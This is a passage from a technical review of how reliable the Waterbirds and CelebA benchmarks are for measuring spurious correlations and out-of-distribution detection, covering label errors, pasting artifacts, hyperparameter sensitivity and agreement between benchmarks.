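Shuffling every pixel destroys the background along with the bird, and it works worst, as the explanation predicts. But shuffling a random 5% of pixels works nearly as well as the targeted methods, even though a person can still recognize the bird. The network learned to be uncertain about these speckled pictures of birds, and this was enough for it to reject most pictures of empty lakes. Perhaps it came to depend on fine detail, such as feathers, missing from both the speckled birds and the empty scenery.

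For CelebA, the 42.6% FPR95 in the main results comes from adding random noise to the whole image, according to the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*. The version that targets influential pixels had an FPR95 of 46.6%, so the best CelebA result didn't require locating the hair.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Waterbirds, raising one setting from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the average FPR95 from 11.4% to 51.8%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs. A user without OOD images to tune on might not find a good value.

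ASCOOD's average accuracy was within about 0.1 points of ordinary training on both datasets, but the paper gives no accuracy by group, so we can't tell whether ASCOOD made the network rely less on the background. The network might still sort birds partly by background but have learned to become uncertain when no intact bird is present. It would then pass the spurious OOD test and still misclassify waterbirds on land. Neither good detection nor good group accuracy guarantees the other.

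### Training on images built like the test set

ASCOOD in effect tries to make its own spurious OOD images for training. Two related methods, Kirby and BackMix, make images that are even closer to the test images. They use inpainting to fill in the area where the object was, which can turn a Waterbirds picture into more or less an empty lake.

The outliers come from the training images, and the network never sees the scenery photographs in the test set, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense. It is a sensible use of prior knowledge for someone who needs a wildlife camera to ignore empty scenes. Group DRO and reweighting also depend on prior knowledge, in the form of environment labels. Zohrabi and colleagues object mainly to the extra work of training with outliers and generating them, which their own detector avoids.

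But training on ruined birds changes what the test measures. Ming and colleagues used the test to see how a network responds to images without label features when it saw no such images in training. After this training, a low FPR95 shows that the network has learned a category of "scenes with no proper bird" and can recognize new members of it. As with the "anything else" class that Li and colleagues tried, this ability may not extend to images unlike the training outliers. Pasting boats onto the lakes would be a useful check, because it puts an intact object where the ruined bird was.

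Another check would be to train ASCOOD at both r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. If ASCOOD removes the influence of the correlation, the difference in detection between the two settings should be smaller than with ERM. If FPR95 falls by the same amount at both, the network has become better at detecting empty scenery in general, but the correlation still harms detection as much as before. The published results cover only one correlation strength for each dataset.

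## How far the two benchmarks can be trusted

Many of the differences between detectors and training methods on Waterbirds and CelebA are only a few points, and faults in the datasets can shift results by more than that. On CelebA, it is also doubtful whether a detector should reject a bald man as out-of-distribution.

### Regenerating Waterbirds

The script that makes Waterbirds chooses at random which birds get the unusual background and which scene goes behind each bird. Zhang and Ranganath looked into this because their results for ordinary training differed considerably from those of Ming and colleagues. They made four versions of the dataset with different random seeds, and the baseline AUROCs varied drastically between versions. The ranking of training methods varied less, both for output-based scores and, in general, for the Mahalanobis score.

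More training runs on the same version don't solve the problem. Suppose the AUROC has a standard deviation of 5 points between versions and another 5 points between runs on one version (invented figures). The average of four runs on a single version then has a standard error of √(25 + 25/4) = 5.6 points, while the usual calculation from those four runs gives 2.5. Sixteen runs would lower the true standard error only to 5.2, whereas one run on each of four versions would lower it to 3.5.

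If two methods are tested on the same version, a hard set of pictures lowers both scores and much of this error cancels, which is probably why the ranking was stable. The error doesn't cancel in the same way between values of r, because each r needs its own version. The rise in FPR95 that Ming and colleagues found on Waterbirds was already small enough to be chance, and the uncertainty is even larger if their four runs at each r shared one version, as seems likely. A better script would keep the random choices fixed and change the backgrounds of only as many birds as the new r requires.

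### Landbirds labelled as waterbirds

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported two errors in Waterbirds. Some landbird species are labelled "waterbird", and some background scenes already contain birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" can also show a waterbird.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute the mislabeling to similar species names, and Jo and colleagues count three affected species. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as "water", but the green-tailed towhee as "land". The three "water" names all contain "tern", so the labeling script probably matched them when searching for terns.

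CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so these three species account for roughly 177 of the 2,663 images labelled "waterbird", or 7%. In the test group of 642 waterbirds on land, that is about 43 images. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on this group, so the published accuracies of 90% to 91% are only about 2 to 3 points below that score. A network trained on the same wrong labels could score higher than 93% by learning to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds.

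Two groups of researchers have measured worst-group accuracy after correcting the data:

| Method | Original data | Corrected data | Corrected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0% (2019 result) | 80.8% | Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues |
| MaskTune | not reported | 86.4% | Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues |
| Group DRO | not reported | 89.3% | Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | Jo and colleagues |
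| Extended group DRO | 90.8% | 95.1% | Jo and colleagues |

The 21-point gain for ERM can't come from the test labels alone. Even if the 2019 network had misclassified all 43 of those images, leaving them out would raise its accuracy only from 60% to about 64%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also removed the pictures with extra birds, and they compared their own network with one that Sagawa and colleagues had trained. Wei and colleagues got 70.7% from ERM on the original data, so differences in training could account for half of the gain.

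Relabelling may also make the task easier. The three species have about 72 training images, nearly all with water backgrounds because the script labelled the birds as waterbirds. Correcting the labels without making new pictures moves these images into the group of landbirds on water, which grows from 184 to about 250, and slightly weakens the correlation.

Jo and colleagues provide better evidence, because they applied the same methods before and after the correction. Their results also show that the change of species lowered group DRO's score by 2.4 points in their experiment with waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. Group DRO scored 91.7% there, which had suggested that the change did no harm. But that experiment leaves the mislabelled species out of the group, so the score should be compared with the 94.1% on corrected labels.

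CUB's species labels also contain errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) puts the error rate at about 4%. Most of these mistakes are presumably between similar species, such as two kinds of tern, and so don't change the Waterbirds label.

The detection test doesn't use the species of the test birds, so wrong labels can affect it only through training. The extra birds are a more direct problem, since the "empty" lakes also come from Places and some may contain ducks. The test counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts a lake with a duck on it. SPROD and nearest neighbours accepted fewer than 5% of the scenes, so clearly visible birds are probably rare enough to matter only when comparing the best detectors. Someone could look through the scenes and remove those with birds.

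### Traces of pasting

Because every bird in Waterbirds is a cut-out and the scenes in the detection test are untouched photographs, a detector could separate the two sets without recognizing birds. It might respond to a hard outline, light from the wrong direction, or a bird that is sharper than its surroundings. Distance-based detectors seem particularly prone to this, because they can respond to anything that all the training images have in common. This concern is inferred from how the images are made rather than from measurements.

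The networks that Ming and colleagues trained accepted most of the bare scenes as in-distribution, so their energy scores can't have depended much on traces of pasting. Concern about these traces applies mainly to the near-perfect Waterbirds scores that detectors reach with pretrained features.

UrbanCars provides a partial check. The extra object remains in its harder test set and is also a cut-out, yet SPROD and nearest neighbours both had AUROCs above 90% in tests by Zohrabi and colleagues. Both the accepted and the rejected images contain pasted objects, so the mere presence of pasting traces can't explain these scores, though it could still contribute to the scores on Waterbirds.

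A direct test would need four kinds of image:

| | With pasting traces | Without pasting traces |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | A Waterbirds test image | An original CUB photograph of a bird on water or in a forest |
| No bird | A lake with a bird-shaped piece of another lake pasted onto it | An untouched Places photograph |

The usual test compares only the top left cell with the bottom right, so the bird and the traces disappear together. A detector that relies on traces would accept more patched lakes than untouched ones and reject many of the original bird photographs.

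### Noisy tags and two genders in CelebA

Zohrabi and colleagues mention that CelebA is known for label noise, though they don't give an error rate. Even a very low rate can matter for the rarest group, blond men. In the test set, 7,535 men are labelled not blond and only 180 are labelled blond. If annotators had wrongly tagged 1% of the men who aren't blond as blond, about 75 of those 180 would have some other hair colour.

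The true rate must be lower than that, because group DRO's predictions match the tags for about 89% of the blond men, and a network can't easily predict random mistakes. But an error rate of 0.25% would produce about 19 wrongly tagged men, enough to account for nearly all of the remaining 11%. Gains beyond 90% on this group may therefore come partly from learning the annotators' habits. Checking the 180 photographs by eye would resolve much of this uncertainty.

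CelebA labels gender with a single tag, male or not, which an annotator assigned from the photograph. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) object that linking hair colour to this binary tag reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking.

The tag is also a poor description of what the network uses. It records how a person looked to someone else, but the network could be responding to make-up, a beard or hair length. Group DRO still did fairly well when Sagawa and colleagues used a lipstick tag instead, so the original tag is not the only way to describe the correlation. Datasets of cars or animals can test the same failure without classifying people, and the main reason to keep CelebA is to compare results with earlier papers.

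### Whether a bald man is outside the classes

The CelebA test makes sense only if "not blond" means "hair of some other colour". Taken literally, the label fits a bald man, but it also fits a lake or a house number, so no image could be out-of-distribution. Zhang and Ranganath adopt the narrower reading when they list "bald" as a label outside the two classes, and Ming and colleagues do the same for grey hair.

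The training set would have to follow the same reading, but anyone without the blond tag goes into the "not blond" class by default. Neither paper says whether bald people were removed from training. If they stayed in, the networks were trained to label bald people "not blond" or "not grey", and a detector that accepts bald men as in-distribution is correct. The size of the training set doesn't show whether they were removed. In Zhang and Ranganath's version, the number of blond men limits that size, so removing bald men from the much larger "not blond" class would not change it.

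Ming and colleagues' networks classified 86.5% of the bald men as "grey", which would be surprising if the training set had contained many bald men marked "not grey". It probably contained few or none, although a small number could have remained among the 1,262 men with other hair colours.

Removing bald people would not be enough, because a hat can also hide the hair. A person in a hat with no blond tag counts as "not blond", so the training data may teach a network to give that answer when no hair is visible. This would fit an odd result from Zohrabi and colleagues, who found that on CelebA both SPROD and nearest neighbours detected bald men better with a small training sample than with the full training set. One possible reason is that a larger set contains more people with hats, shaved heads or thin hair, so a bald man is more likely to have a close match. Zohrabi and colleagues did not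 test this explanation, and the wrong tags in the larger set could also contribute.

A cleaner version of the CelebA task would define both classes by a visible hair colour, such as blond against black or brown. CelebA has tags for these colours, baldness and hats, so researchers could exclude people whose hair is missing or hidden. A bald man would then have no valid label. Whether a system should decline to classify him depends on its purpose, because "no" is an adequate answer for someone who only wants to know whether he is blond.

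### Three results for the same score

Three papers report very different results for the maximum softmax probability on bald men in CelebA. The last column is from *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, published in 2026.

| | Ming and colleagues | Zohrabi and colleagues | Outlier synthesis paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 68.2% | 46.0% | 82.5% |
| FPR95 | 83.7% | 98.7% | 56.0% |
| Label | Grey or not | Blond or not | Grey or not |
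| Correlation strength, r | about 0.8 | 0.9 | about 0.8 |
| Network | ResNet-18, trained on the task | ResNet-50, left unchanged | ResNet-18, trained on the task |

The first and last columns describe the same task, but their AUROCs differ by 14 points. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the gap, since the energy score's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points across Ming and colleagues' runs. The label, the correlation strength and the type of network are the same, which leaves the choice of photographs and the training settings as possible causes. The softmax score also seems fragile on this task. On Ming and colleagues' networks, switching to the energy score raised the AUROC from 68.2% to 82.0%, a gain almost equal to the difference between the papers.

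Several things change at once between Ming and colleagues' 68.2% and Zohrabi and colleagues' 46.0%:

- *Network size* explains little. Zohrabi and colleagues got 47.6% with an unchanged ResNet-18, only 1.6 points more than with the ResNet-50.
- *Correlation strength* probably explains some of the gap. Going from r = 0.7 to about 0.8 lowered Ming and colleagues' energy AUROC by 1.3 points, and Zhang and Ranganath found further losses at 0.9.
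- *Fine-tuning* could work in either direction. It generally made detection worse on Waterbirds, but training on hair colour may teach a network about hair that it didn't learn from ImageNet.
- *The choice of label* could matter a lot. Zhang and Ranganath give it as the reason why their own CelebA results differ from those of Ming and colleagues.

The label matters because it determines whether baldness and gender push the prediction towards the same answer. As an invented example, suppose being a man shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the class where most men are, and having no visible blond or grey hair shifts them by 1 towards "not blond" or "not grey". In the blond task, both shifts are towards "not blond", so they add up to 3, a confidence of 95%. In the grey task, gender shifts the prediction towards "grey" and the missing hair shifts it towards "not grey", which leaves 1, or 73%. The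 same bald man could therefore be much harder to detect in the blond task.

The three AUROCs come from different tests, so to find the real contributions, someone would have to train the same networks on both labels at the same values of r, with and without fine-tuning.

### Whether benchmarks agree

If Waterbirds and CelebA both measure resistance to spurious correlations, methods that do well on one should do well on the other. Bell and colleagues checked this using published worst-group accuracies of 22 training methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied settings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Accuracies varied about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, so the disagreement isn't due to one benchmark being too easy to separate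 the methods.

Bell and colleagues then proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty. They measure this difficulty as

K = log [P(worst group's labels | images, reweighted network) / P(worst group's labels | images, ERM network)]

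K is large when a network trained to ignore the correlation predicts the worst group much better than an ERM network does, and near zero when the correlation makes little difference. On modified versions of both Waterbirds and CelebA, K rose with the correlation strength, as it should.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
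|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so higher values are better. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements, while ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet photographs, meets none.

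The high score for Waterbirds may be somewhat inflated because the benchmarks it is compared with include Citybirds, a near-copy with the same K, which makes agreement easier. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a check, using urban and rural backgrounds. The best method on Waterbirds is also uncertain. In the published results it was DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, but in Bell and colleagues' own runs it was LISA, which trains on mixtures of images.

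They suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its K and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. That choice beat the method with the best overall average on six of eight datasets, with a gain of about two points on Waterbirds.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, suggests one reason benchmarks might disagree. In a simplified linear model, an environment feature adds to the score for the correct class when it matches the label and subtracts from it otherwise. Suppose a car contributes 2, the background 2.5 and a nearby object 1. An image with the wrong background but the usual object scores 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the classifier gets it right. If training removes the influence of the object, the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong. UrbanCars can reveal this side effect because it tracks two environment features, whereas Waterbirds and CelebA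 each track only one.

All of this concerns the group test. For detection, the results that Zohrabi and colleagues published for twelve detectors allow a similar comparison. These are the correlations between the detectors' AUROCs on each pair of datasets:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.70 | – |
| UrbanCars | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Spurious ImageNet | −0.07 | −0.15 |

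The three datasets with two classes rank the detectors fairly similarly, but rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA don't predict which detectors do well on the datasets with many classes. With twelve detectors, any correlation between about −0.58 and 0.58 could be chance, so we can conclude little from the negative values. Several of the detectors are also closely related methods, and all of them used the same ResNet-50. Still, a good rank on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a detector will work on a classifier with 24 or 100 classes.

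### SpuriVerse and vision-language models

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* introduced a larger test for models that answer questions about images. It started from questions that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered wrongly. People and models then selected the errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation and checked them with generated images. The benchmark covers 124 kinds of correlation, each with one real image and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 multiple-choice questions.

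The best of the fifteen models tested in 2025 answered 37.1% correctly. Such errors are less common in ordinary use than this score suggests, because the questions come from a strong model's failures, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Fine-tuning on generated examples raised accuracy to 78.4% on kinds of correlation the model had not seen in training, which a benchmark with a single correlation could not have tested.

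SpuriVerse extends the group test to far more correlations than Waterbirds and CelebA cover. It does not extend the detection test, because every question has a correct option and a model never has to recognize that none of the answers applies.
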